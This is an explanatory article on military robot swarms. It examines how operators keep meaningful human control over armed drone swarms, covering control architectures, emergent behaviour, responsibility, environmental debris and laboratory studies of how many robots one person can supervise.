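# Military robot swarms: environmental damage and human control

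## What a military robot swarm is, and what the two concerns are

A military robot swarm is a group of robots, usually small aircraft, that coordinate with each other on a shared task while one person or a few people direct the group as a whole. Armed forces hope to use swarms to search large areas, guard perimeters and overwhelm air defences by sending more machines than the defender can shoot down. The first concern is whether the people in charge keep real control over the force the swarm uses. The second is what happens to land, water and wildlife when armies launch very large numbers of expendable machines and do not collect them afterwards.

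### Swarms, large numbers and single operators

News reports and defence ministries use the word "swarm" loosely, for almost any group of drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, found no agreed definition and proposed a working one: several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a common goal. A swarm differs from other groups of robots because its members respond to one another. Experts disagree on the minimum size, with some accepting two robots and others wanting at least forty.

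*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes how this works in a swarm that has no central controller. Each drone repeatedly reads its position and speed from its sensors, exchanges these figures with the other drones by radio or some other link, computes how far away the others are and how fast they are moving relative to itself, and uses the results to work out its next movement. The software balances three goals: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping the group together. If an obstacle blocks the way, the software gives the first two more weight, and the formation may stretch for a while. The group's path arises from the drones' interactions and is not written into any one drone's program. Engineers call this emergent behaviour.

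Even a few weapons can form a swarm if they coordinate with one another. In 2021 the US Air Force dropped four guided bombs that exchanged data to settle which of them would hit which target, as part of a programme called Golden Horde (Scientific American, *How Drone Swarms Work*). The 1,218 drones that Intel flew in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm in this sense, because an external computer commanded each drone and the drones made no decisions of their own. *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) notes that the press described a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy as a swarm attack, although it involved several remotely controlled aircraft that did not coordinate with one another.

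Single operator, multi-platform control falls between these. One person directs several uncrewed vehicles through software, whether or not the vehicles coordinate among themselves. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary by Robert Tollast for the British defence think tank, gives the example of an operator using a mission-planning application to send tens of fixed-wing drones on a long-range strike. Tollast thinks "single operator, multi-platform control" describes current technology better than "swarm" does. He expects the boundary between the two to blur, because it is not technically hard to let the drones in such a salvo reroute themselves when they meet jamming. An observer on the ground often cannot tell the arrangements apart, because they differ in their software, which militaries rarely publish.

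Armies took the idea from swarm robotics, a research field inspired by ants, birds and fish, whose complex group behaviour comes from simple individuals acting on local information. In 2006 researchers at MIT flew small groups of drones, but the flights took weeks to plan and the drones relied on a ground computer for their data because they could not carry enough computing power. Harvard researchers ran a swarm of about a thousand small robots in 2014. A year later the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station, and better chips then allowed more of the processing to happen on board. In late 2016 the US military released about a hundred small drones called Perdix from a fighter aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later pursued swarms of up to 250 robots under one person in its OFFSET programme. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's 2020 study still found that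 every swarm at the time was in development or testing and none was in operational use. Drone swarms were the main focus of this year's trials by British, American and Australian troops, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), although Tollast still sees no swarming on any meaningful scale in Ukraine.

### Autonomy, one function at a time

It is more useful to ask which functions a weapon performs without a person than whether it "is autonomous". For an armed swarm, the main functions are navigating, keeping formation, selecting a target and attacking it. A drone can fly a route and hold its place in a formation by itself but still need a person to choose what it strikes.

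Law-makers also classify weapons by function. A bill in the U.S. Congress defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has already selected. Such a weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets on its own. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm of this sort. The operator chooses a target and authorises the attack, and the swarm's software then picks which drone will carry it out, using criteria such as distance and payload.

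An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly these words, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view, which the Red Cross and many campaigners against such weapons share. The definition's weakness is its breadth, since it covers missile interceptors and even landmines, which armies have had for decades. Narrower definitions exclude too much. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no autonomous weapons and planned none. Lundgren and Wood keep the broad definition as a base and recommend adding details for each system. In 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons that largely follows the broad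 definition but adds that the weapon can cause loss of life.

Swarms and autonomous weapons are independent categories. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. It operates alone, so it is not a swarm, but it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, analyses how it selects targets in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Before launch, people decide that active enemy radars are lawful targets, load a library of radar signatures and set how close a match must be. After launch, the weapon searches for emissions, compares them with the library and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People therefore choose the category of target, and the machine finds the individual radar. Sari concludes that people and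 machines share the process of target selection, and that the useful question is which parts each performs.

### In the loop, on the loop, and meaningful control

Military writers classify weapons by the role a person plays in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no further intervention. The *Defense Primer*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, also calls this "full autonomy". A weapon with a human on the loop can still count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because it will attack if the supervisor does nothing.

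These labels describe a person's place in the process but not how much that person can do. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, looked at air defence systems, which are not swarms but have combined automation and human supervision since the 1960s. Operators who mostly watch may have lost track of the situation by the time they must suddenly act. They may also not understand how the system reached its assessment, and they often have only a couple of seconds to decide. Bode found such problems among the causes of real failures that happened with a human in or on the loop, including the shooting down of civilian airliners and attacks on friendly forces.

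Campaigners, and later diplomats, adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for what the labels leave out. Its meaning is still contested, but most versions require people to understand the weapon and the situation well enough to foresee what it is likely to do. People must also decide what it may attack, where and for how long, and be able to limit or stop its use of force. Someone must be answerable for the result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes turning part of this into specific limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which armies may use autonomous weapons.

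Philosophers have a more exact version with two conditions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) applies them to drone swarms, chiefly those for disaster response. The first condition, tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people responsible for it. If civilians enter an area or a commander changes the instructions, the swarm must change its behaviour accordingly. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. Both conditions may go unmet if a supervisor merely confirms the actions proposed on a screen. Longo warns that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures caused by designers and institutions.

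Sari complains that abstractions like meaningful human control "frame the problem, but say little about what compliance requires" in concrete cases. That is a fair criticism of the phrase on its own, but less so of the ICRC's list of limits, which a commander could check before a launch. The phrase is still in use. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, again urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

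### The concern about control

Swarms make all this harder because one person is in charge of dozens or hundreds of robots. By contrast, keeping a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people, according to an estimate that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite. Nobody can steer that many robots individually, and an operator who tried would undo the coordination that makes the swarm useful. The operator instead gives the swarm as a whole a task, an area or a target, and software divides the work among the robots.

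The operator loses detail in this shift. Keeping track of many machines strains attention. Verbruggen points out that the link between operator and swarm has limited capacity, and that the robots' own messages may take up some of it. The swarm's behavior is also hard to predict, because engineers have no general method for working out how a group will behave from the rules each robot follows. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood and colleagues (2026) also ask what an armed drone does when it loses contact with the rest of the swarm or with its leader, a question that does not arise with a single drone.

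An early test shows that using few weapons and restricting their behaviour does not remove the risk. In December 2020, the Golden Horde programme flew two weapons whose software could choose only from a pre-written playbook of tactics, which gives people some control over what the weapons may do. The weapons bombed the wrong target. One failed trial of an immature system is little evidence of how often such errors would happen, and Verbruggen does not identify the cause.

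Some experts go further and argue that swarms are unpredictable by nature, so nobody can meaningfully control them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept that this may be true of some swarms but deny that the technology makes it inevitable, because designers can choose what orders people give and how the robots divide up tasks. Much of the dispute is about what an operator needs to know about each machine to be accountable for the group, which has so far been debated more than measured.

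### The concern about the environment

The second concern, environmental damage, also arises from how cheap the machines are. Tollast writes that the chips, cameras and sensors for autonomous navigation have become cheap enough to be "consumable like ammunition". Verbruggen writes that a swarm can keep operating after losing a few members, and that replacing them may cost little. Commanders can therefore plan on losses that they would never accept with crewed aircraft. Lost machines leave behind debris such as batteries, plastic or composite airframes, circuit boards and sometimes unexploded warheads. Fibre-optic drones, which a pilot steers through a thin cable, also leave the cable on the ground. Noise and explosions can disturb wildlife, and building, transporting and charging the machines takes energy.

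Verbruggen compares armed drones that crash or malfunction with cluster munitions, whose unexploded bomblets can harm people and the environment long after an attack. The comparison is plausible, but she gives no measurements, and little research on swarms has examined the subject. Most environmental evidence comes from drones that human pilots fly one at a time. That evidence is still relevant to swarms, because a wrecked drone leaves the same battery and explosive in the soil whether a pilot or a program steered it. Swarming mainly changes how many drones one person can send, and the total damage depends heavily on that number.

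Not all of the evidence applies to swarms. A fibre-optic cable connects a drone to its own pilot, and drones manoeuvring around one another would risk tangling their cables, so findings about cable litter may fit swarms poorly. It is also uncertain whether coordination means more wreckage per target. Tollast cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, launched without good planning software, achieve less per drone than smaller salvos. Better coordination could let an army destroy the same target with fewer machines, or it could make large attacks so easy that armies launch far more of them.

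## Conceptual studies: what it means to control a swarm

Conceptual studies of swarm control draw on interviews with engineers and officers, the robotics literature and the law of war. None involved flying a swarm, and most were written between 2019 and 2023, when armed forces had done little more than demonstrate swarms. The studies are therefore more useful for identifying where control could fail than for estimating how often it would.

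### Command, control and coordination

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separate "command" from "control", which soldiers treat as a single phrase, and add a third term, "coordination". Command is the order a person gives the swarm. Control is the way software passes the order on and divides it into tasks for individual robots, an arrangement known as the control architecture. Coordination is how the robots carry out those tasks among themselves. While the swarm is in the air, people take part mainly through command. They shape control and coordination beforehand, when they design the software and choose which version to use.

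Orders differ in how much they leave to the machines. By 2020 swarms in tests could follow simple orders, such as searching an area or patrolling a perimeter. Even these require a good deal of programming. Before a swarm can find red things and form a protective boundary around them, an engineer must define "red thing" and "protective boundary" in code. More ambitious projects let a commander state an intention, such as securing the perimeter of a fire, and leave the robots to work out what that requires. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to act on an order like "take that hill". Today's language models, which came later, can turn an ordinary sentence into a plan for a machine, but someone still has to check that the plan matches what the commander meant.

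An operator can also choose from a library of programmed behaviours, or approve and reject actions that the machines propose. The loosest form of command is to set limits of space and time and leave the rest to the swarm. When the US Air Force began testing its Perdix drones, it asked for a flight plan for each one. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their paths in flight, so the planners had to ask for a "box" to fly in instead.

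Once a person has given an order, it can reach the robots in four ways:

- With a central controller, one robot in the swarm receives the order and gives each of the others its task, much as an air traffic control centre directs aircraft.
- In a hierarchy, the order goes to several squad leaders, which pass instructions to their own squads. Relaying takes longer as the group grows.
- With ensemble-level control, the operator broadcasts the order to the whole swarm and each robot works out its own contribution.
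- With behavioural control, every robot carries the same library of behaviours and the operator tells the swarm which one to run. This is easier to predict than ensemble-level control, but it copes badly with situations for which nobody wrote a behaviour.

The robots then need a method of coordinating. In the simplest, one robot leads and the others follow it or do the jobs it assigns. Robots can also vote on a course of action or hold an auction, in which each bids on a task according to the resources it would need, and the best bid wins. Engineers can instead give the swarm a formula that scores possible actions, for example by how much each would reduce damage to a ship, and the robots choose the action with the highest score. Robots that cannot exchange messages can still react to what their neighbours do, as starlings do in a flock. A swarm may combine these methods, for instance by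 voting on shared data while following a leader's route.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked the four architectures by resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and how easily an operator can intervene. No architecture came first on every measure. A central controller makes the swarm easier to predict and redirect, but an enemy who destroys that one robot may cripple the group. A broadcast order takes effect quickly and leaves no single point of failure, but it makes the swarm less predictable. The rankings are the authors' own judgements, based on their research, and assume that all other conditions are equal. On these rankings, choosing an architecture is a decision about human control as well as engineering. A commander trying to overwhelm air defences may want speed and resilience, while one attacking unprotected targets may put predictability first.

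### One search order in two swarms

Suppose an operator orders twenty unarmed drones to search a valley and report any vehicles. In a centrally controlled swarm, one drone receives the order, divides the valley into strips and assigns them. The others send their sightings back to it, and it passes a combined list to the operator. In a decentralised swarm that uses auctions, all twenty drones receive the order. Each bids on the strips based on how far it would have to fly and how much battery it would use, and each strip goes to the drone with the lowest bid.

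The operator of the central swarm can get the whole plan from one machine before any drone sets off, notice that a strip crosses a village, and remove that strip. In the auction swarm, the operator can check the order and the valley's boundary in advance, but the plan exists only after the bidding and may be spread over twenty machines. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) notes that people cannot readily perceive the exchanges such a swarm uses to reach agreement. They therefore struggle to judge how close it is to agreeing.

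The operator of the central swarm changes or stops the search by sending one message to the controller, which relays it. In the auction swarm, the message has to reach every drone, directly or through its neighbours. Any drone that misses it carries on with the old order, so the two parts of the swarm may follow different orders for a while. After a change, the drones that received the message must also bid again.

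If the central controller is destroyed, another drone must take over. Designers can set a simple rule in advance for choosing the successor, such as the drone with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, but that drone must have the equipment and software to lead. In the auction swarm no drone is indispensable, and if one is destroyed, the others can bid for its strip.

If the radio link to the swarm fails, neither design lets the operator inspect, change or stop anything, and the drones do whatever somebody decided before launch. They might return, land, circle until the link comes back, or finish the job. Finishing an unarmed search does little harm. But if the drones carry warheads and have orders to attack any vehicles they find, their ability to work through jamming means they could carry out an attack that the operator would have called off.

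### Why steering a swarm is difficult

Verbruggen, writing for a consortium of European think tanks that advises the EU on arms control, sorts the difficulties of controlling a swarm into four groups: demands on the operator's attention, interface design, broken communications, and the unpredictability of some swarms.

Each added robot demands more of an operator's attention, and laboratory experiments have measured how many robots one person can handle. Part of the difficulty is that the number of possible combinations of states grows exponentially. If each drone can be searching, tracking or returning, ten drones have 59,049 possible combinations and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Engineers call this a state space explosion, and it makes swarms hard to test as well as to operate, since nobody can try every combination. Operators tend to judge a swarm by its visible shape and movement, even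 though a swarm in a tidy formation may be doing its job badly.

An interface determines which decisions an operator can make. Verbruggen's examples are two American air defence systems, neither of them a swarm. Commanders using the naval Aegis system write rules for each deployment, and someone must insert a physical key before it can fire. Patriot operators choose between modes that the designers programmed. The commander's intentions therefore shape Aegis's behaviour more than Patriot's, which depends more on what the designers intended. Verbruggen expects most battlefield swarms to use playbooks of prepared tactics, which resemble Patriot's modes. If none of the tactics fits the situation, the operator can only pick the least bad one.

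An operator can also steer a swarm indirectly, by acting on individual robots or their surroundings. The operator can change a setting such as the distance the robots keep from one another, pilot one robot so that its neighbours respond, or place virtual markers on the map that attract or repel the group. The operator needs a good idea of how the swarm will respond, which novices in particular lack.

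Delays make a swarm harder to control. A swarm takes time to settle after an order, and a second order that arrives too early can have the opposite of its intended effect. Repeatedly telling a half-scattered swarm to regroup, for example, may scatter it further. The operator sometimes does best to leave the swarm alone, which researchers call "neglect benevolence". This is hard for a soldier who has just seen something go wrong. Many military tasks need constant control or split-second decisions, and Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for such tasks.

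A weapon's movement also makes its effects harder to predict. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, compares newer autonomous weapons with older air defence guns such as the Phalanx. The guns stay in one place, close to their crew, and fire at a narrow class of incoming targets, so the crew knows roughly where any force will land. The user of a weapon that roams in search of targets may not know where or when it will attack, and so cannot be sure who will be nearby.

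This is already true of a single loitering munition like the Harpy. In a swarm, several machines may find different targets within a short time, and the user would have to make a legal judgement about each. Kayser and Pletsch also warn of error cascades, in which one faulty drone affects the behaviour of others. For instance, a drone that mistakes a bus for an army truck could draw its neighbours to the bus.

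### Does emergent behaviour rule out human control?

At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, some participants argued that autonomous swarms are inherently unpredictable. The argument that humans cannot control such swarms builds on this claim. It holds that a person must be able to foresee what a weapon will do in order to control it, and that nobody can foresee emergent behaviour, so nobody controls a swarm that relies on it.

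The second step has good technical support. Engineers can verify that each robot does what its designers specified, but this does not verify how the group will behave. They usually arrive at a desired group behaviour by trial and error, changing the robots' rules a little and running the swarm again. Mathematical models of whole swarms often fail in practice because messages are not synchronised, no robot has complete information, and designers add some randomness so that the robots do not all do the same thing at once. Most tests take place in simulations or laboratories, without the noise and changing conditions that cause much of the unpredictability. Some researchers doubt that an operator could reliably abort a mission once a swarm's emergent behaviour had started to go wrong.

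Some researchers in the literature that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli review take the opposite view. They hold that certain simple group behaviours are predictable even when the details are not, and that people, who are good at spotting patterns, may learn to recognise and correct what a swarm is doing. Verbruggen is more pessimistic overall but accepts that engineers may eventually find ways to verify group behaviour.

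Much of the disagreement is about what a person needs to foresee. The operator cannot predict the exact path of each drone in the valley and, for most purposes, does not need to. The operator does need to know that the drones will stay in the valley, stop after an hour and attack only the permitted kind of target. The main reply to the argument from emergence is that people can set such limits before launch.

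*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, develops the idea for autonomous weapons of every kind. Users of these weapons do not know exactly what the weapons will strike, or when and where. They can compensate by restricting the weapon's type of target, area, running time and size of effects, and by including a fail-safe. They can also control the surroundings, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out while it operates. Finally, they can supervise the weapon and intervene. Kayser and Pletsch add limits specific to swarms, including the number of machines, the number of targets, the payloads and what each robot may do.

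The objection to this reply is that engineers may not know which rules will keep a swarm within bounds, because they still lack a general method for predicting how a group will behave from its members' rules.

The objection is strong against some limits but weak against those that hold for each drone separately. If no drone can arm its warhead outside the valley, the swarm cannot attack outside the valley, whatever pattern its members form. The same goes for a timer that disarms each drone after an hour. We need no theory of emergence to show that these limits hold for the group. They do depend on working sensors, however, and a drone that receives false GPS signals may miscalculate which side of the boundary it is on.

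Limiting each drone does not necessarily limit what the drones do jointly. If ten drones each have permission to attack one vehicle, all ten may pick the same one, parked beside a house. Each drone has then followed its own rule, but the combined explosion is far larger than the commander intended. A rule that allows no more than two drones per target would prevent this only if the drones can keep a shared count, which becomes unreliable when jamming cuts their communications. Arming only two of the ten drones is a cruder limit, but it is safer here because it does not require a shared count.

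Limits set in advance also go out of date. Boulanin and colleagues point out that people and objects can gain or lose legal protection quickly, as their behaviour or use changes. A vehicle that matched the target description at launch may be carrying wounded people ten minutes later. They therefore insist that control at earlier stages, such as design and testing, cannot replace judgement about the particular attack at the point of use. A short running time helps because the facts have less time to change. Verbruggen goes further, arguing that some control during the mission is necessary because a swarm has many more possible actions after launch than a munition does.

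Supervision is not enough on its own either. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's proposed staffing rule of one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Under this rule, twenty drones with one payload each would need forty-one people, which would defeat the purpose of a swarm.

Emergence alone, then, does not make human control impossible. The argument that it does is most convincing for a large armed swarm that operates for hours over a wide area where civilians live, with an unreliable link to its operator. It is weak for a small swarm that attacks ships of a known type in an empty stretch of sea and disarms itself after twenty minutes. Kayser and Pletsch would similarly limit emergent behaviour and prohibit swarms that remain unpredictable despite the limits.

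### What the military wants from emergence

Armed forces may not want to limit a swarm tightly, because tight limits can also restrict the behaviour that makes it useful. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, studied American military documents, think-tank reports and the robotics literature, and found that they describe emergence as both the reason to use a swarm and its main danger. A swarm can reorganise after losses and find solutions that nobody programmed because of the same interactions that make it hard to predict. Hälterlein argues that designers who copy a natural swarm also copy its risks.

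Hälterlein traces the attitude to complexity science, the study of systems whose many parts influence one another, which American military thinkers took up in the 1990s. One of them, Major John Schmitt, told a conference that the aim was to keep an organisation "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'", where it would be most adaptive. A Pentagon research programme later concluded that nobody can control such a system directly and that commanders must do so indirectly. Hälterlein calls this governing at the "edge of chaos". Commanders who interfere too little leave dangerous behaviour unchecked, but too much interference destroys the adaptability the military wants and may even trigger the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

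In practice this leads to mission command, in which a commander states the goal and leaves the execution to subordinates, in this case machines. It also leads to what developers call human–swarm teaming, in which information flows both ways and the operator becomes one participant in a network. However, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whose 2000 RAND Corporation study did much to popularise swarming as a tactic, doubted that military swarms should be fully autonomous. They wanted someone to keep "topsight", a view of the whole.

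Hälterlein holds that neither a human on the loop nor advance programming can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks, because even a small change may have an uncertain effect on the swarm. He is right, but no weapon is free of such risk, and the usual versions of meaningful human control do not require it to be. His evidence is also mostly about what planners and developers hope for, and many actual designs are more conservative, such as the Golden Horde bombs, which follow a fixed playbook. His account of incentives is more useful. If armies value swarms for doing things that nobody planned, they have a standing reason to loosen the limits that would keep a swarm predictable.

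### Who answers for what the group does

In a hypothetical case, an armed swarm converges on a farm and kills the people there. The operator ordered an attack on military vehicles and did not foresee these deaths. The engineers can show that every drone met its specification. The commander relied on tests that covered only a tiny share of the situations the swarm might meet. None of these people chose the outcome, though each had some influence over it.

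Verbruggen sees two moral problems here. One is that operators may feel less responsible when they act through many networked machines, since people ordinarily think responsibility requires full control of an action. The other is that the law may still hold them fully responsible, which unfairly burdens someone struggling to control a weapon that others designed. This second problem is close to the "moral crumple zone" that Longo describes. Adding more people to supervise the machines on screens would not solve either problem.

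One answer is to judge the commander by the decision to launch. A commander who knows that a swarm's behaviour is unpredictable, and sends it over farmland anyway, has knowingly risked other people's lives. On this view, unpredictability is a reason to blame the commander more. This works less well if the commander had good grounds to trust the swarm, for example because a testing agency had certified it. Responsibility then shifts towards the people who approved the weapon, and may be so divided that no individual has done anything a court would punish.

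Kayser and Pletsch argue that, to be responsible for an attack, users must be able to predict its effects beforehand and explain them afterwards. Users do not need to know the mathematics, just as a driver does not need to understand a combustion engine, but they must know what will trigger an attack and how their own decisions affect it. Kayser and Pletsch count intelligence officers, legal advisers and commanders as users, along with operators, and want each to remain answerable for their part.

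Explaining an attack afterwards requires records. Verbruggen mentions logging every decision a weapon makes as one way to let operators review its use. This is difficult for a decentralised swarm because the record may be split across many machines, some of which exploded in the attack.

Hälterlein doubts that individual responsibility fits such weapons at all. He describes the combined agency of people and swarm as collective and emergent, and argues that the dangers multiply if lawyers look only at the human or only at the machine. This is a fair description of how the harm comes about, but it does not establish whom a court should try or a victim should sue. Hälterlein says he does not want to abandon legal standards, but he leaves open what should replace individual responsibility.

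### Large armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Some analysts think the largest swarms belong in a category of their own. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms and weapons of mass destruction, argued this in a study for a US Air Force research centre, but limited his argument to armed, fully autonomous drone swarms. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he defines "fully autonomous" as able to both move and select targets without human involvement, and a swarm as several drones that collaborate on shared objectives.

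Kallenborn argues first that an attacker can exceed any death toll chosen as the threshold for mass destruction by adding more drones. His second argument is that such a weapon could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers, so its harm would be indiscriminate as well as large. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a notice for a talk he gave at a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, links the weapon's danger to the limits of machine decision-making combined with the complexity of swarms. It compares the weapon to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly small nuclear ones. If such swarms are weapons of mass destruction, Kallenborn argues, various existing treaties apply, states may have grounds for military intervention against them, and governments should negotiate new agreements to stop their spread.

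The argument from scale is insufficient by itself, because enough artillery shells would also pass any threshold, and few people call artillery a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn therefore needs the second part, which depends on how well the software recognises targets. That could improve, and it will differ between swarms. A very large, fully autonomous swarm that attacks only warships at sea might not threaten many civilians.

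Autonomy and coordination also probably do not mark the right boundary. Choussat (2026) argues that drones will be able to threaten civilians indiscriminately well before they can pick out hardened military targets on a battlefield. To threaten civilians, they need only navigate buildings, track people and carry a simple explosive. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible has little need to divide targets carefully among the drones, so a thousand uncoordinated drones could cause a massacre and still fall outside Kallenborn's definition.

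Kallenborn himself qualifies the comparison with nuclear weapons. His study finds that armed autonomous swarms could be effective at causing mass casualties and, in some contexts, useful for assassination or for keeping an enemy out of an area, but would probably make a poor strategic deterrent. According to George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he also does not support a broad ban on autonomous weapons, because they are hard to define. He would rather single out the most dangerous uses, such as combining many autonomous weapons into one massive swarm. It is unclear whether a treaty could define that narrower class any more easily, since inspectors would have to identify the weapons in it by their software.

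## Laboratory experiments: how many robots one person can supervise

Since the early 2000s, researchers have measured how many robots one person can supervise, usually by giving volunteers different numbers of simulated robots to manage. Most of the experiments use civilian tasks, such as searching for victims or inspecting buildings. In some experiments the robots do not coordinate with one another, so the results concern one person controlling several separate robots rather than a swarm.

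### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can direct before performance falls below a set level. Engineers estimate it from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave a robot alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with a robot that wants attention. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, take the measure from earlier work by Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich:

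fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Each robot occupies the operator for its interaction time (IT) and then runs alone for its neglect time (NT). During NT, the operator can deal with other robots, each of which also takes IT. If IT is 10 seconds and NT is 90 seconds, the full cycle lasts 100 seconds, so the operator can handle ten robots and get back to the first just as it needs help again.

For the operator to supervise 100 robots with the same interaction time, each robot would have to run alone for 990 seconds, or sixteen and a half minutes. If neglect time stayed at 90 seconds, the operator would have to deal with each robot in under a second.

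An operator can avoid this limit by giving orders to groups. If a group of 20 robots takes no more of the operator's time than a single robot did, an operator who could supervise ten robots can now supervise ten groups, or 200 robots. But each robot then gets an average of only half a second of attention in every 100 seconds, instead of ten seconds. The operator may know that a group is searching the east bank of a river without knowing that one of its drones is following an ambulance.

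A high fan-out means only that performance stayed above a chosen level. If that level refers to the area searched, the swarm can meet it even while one drone causes serious harm, so a high fan-out does not prove that the operator had control.

The formula also overestimates how many robots one person can supervise. An operator working at full fan-out is busy every second, so if two robots need help at once, one has to wait. Robots that depend on one another can also take more effort to supervise than the same number working separately. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two vehicles pushing a box, where the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight.

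### The early limit of about eight robots

In an early experiment by Olsen and Bart Wood, people assigned destinations to simulated robots in a search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots tailed off after about eight. Later work put the limit at eight to twelve. Other researchers found that experienced operators could handle two drones but struggled with three when the drones needed a lot of control.

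These numbers are compatible because NT and IT depend on the task, the robots' autonomy and the interface. Olsen and Wood suspected that their plateau was specific to the task. It is best read as a result about one kind of robot in one kind of search, not as a fixed limit of the human mind.

Becker and colleagues built an online game in which each player steered up to 500 simulated robots, all of which received the same command, and recorded more than 11,000 sessions. Players pushing an object through a maze were fastest with around 130 robots. In another task, players who saw only the group's average position and spread finished sooner than players who saw every robot. Early testers had found it overwhelming to track 100 robots individually.

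The robots in the game made no decisions and did not coordinate, so they were not a swarm. The result about displays is still relevant because it suggests that hiding individual robots can help an operator move the group. But if an armed swarm's display hid individual drones, the operator might not notice one that had strayed.

### Knowing the mission but losing track of the drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of detail directly. Six experienced drone pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that displayed a miniature model of a city centre. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate seven-minute inspections of five buildings. Software flew the drones and divided the walls among them, but the pilot could change their routes and had to step in when a drone lost its GPS signal or came close to a collision. Three times in each session, the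 researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilot, for example, which buildings had drones working on them and why any drones had stopped.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
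| Reported workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The pilots' awareness of the mission fell only slightly, but their awareness of the drones dropped sharply between 5 and 10 drones. Larger fleets still inspected more in total. Multiplying the averages gives about 200 of the 532 inspection points for 5 drones and 480 for 15. Output per drone may have fallen partly because the largest fleet was running out of wall to inspect. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely.

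With five drones, the pilots adjusted routes to make the inspection more efficient, but with fifteen they mostly responded to alarms. One explained, "When the fleet size is too large, my priority is to keep everyone safe". This is a sensible way to divide attention, but it depends on the software recognising when something is wrong, and a drone that misidentifies a target with high confidence raises no alarm.

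Xu and colleagues also estimated the fan-out for this task from earlier trial runs. A drone needed help about every 263 seconds, and interventions averaged about 25 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6 drones. They call this an upper bound, because radio delays and real danger would make interventions slower and more frequent. They consider five to ten drones a more practical range.

*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a true swarm, in which 20 simulated robots searched for a hidden target by sharing their best positions with their neighbours. The 31 participants, mostly students, used a tablet to mark hazards for the robots to avoid and to free trapped ones. They brought at least one robot closer to the target in 98% of tasks and kept more than half the robots working in nearly 94%. Measuring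 performance this way treats the robots as expendable, which is reasonable for a search, but researchers studying an armed swarm would also need to record what the stray robots did.

### When automation fails

More autonomy lengthens neglect time, but it can leave the operator badly prepared for the moments when the robots need help. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model helped plan a swarm's tasks while researchers recorded volunteers' heart rate and skin response. Volunteers were under less strain when the plan ran without their help, but the strain rose when steps failed and they had to go back to the language model. An average over the whole mission would understate the workload during these failures, when human control matters most.

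Giving operators too little work is also a problem, as Bode found with air defence systems. Hussein and Abbass (2018) review other research that supports this in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*. In a broader survey, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018) warn that if a swarm performs well at first, its operator is unlikely to notice when it later fails. A reliable swarm may therefore get less useful supervision than an unreliable one.

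### When the swarm changes size

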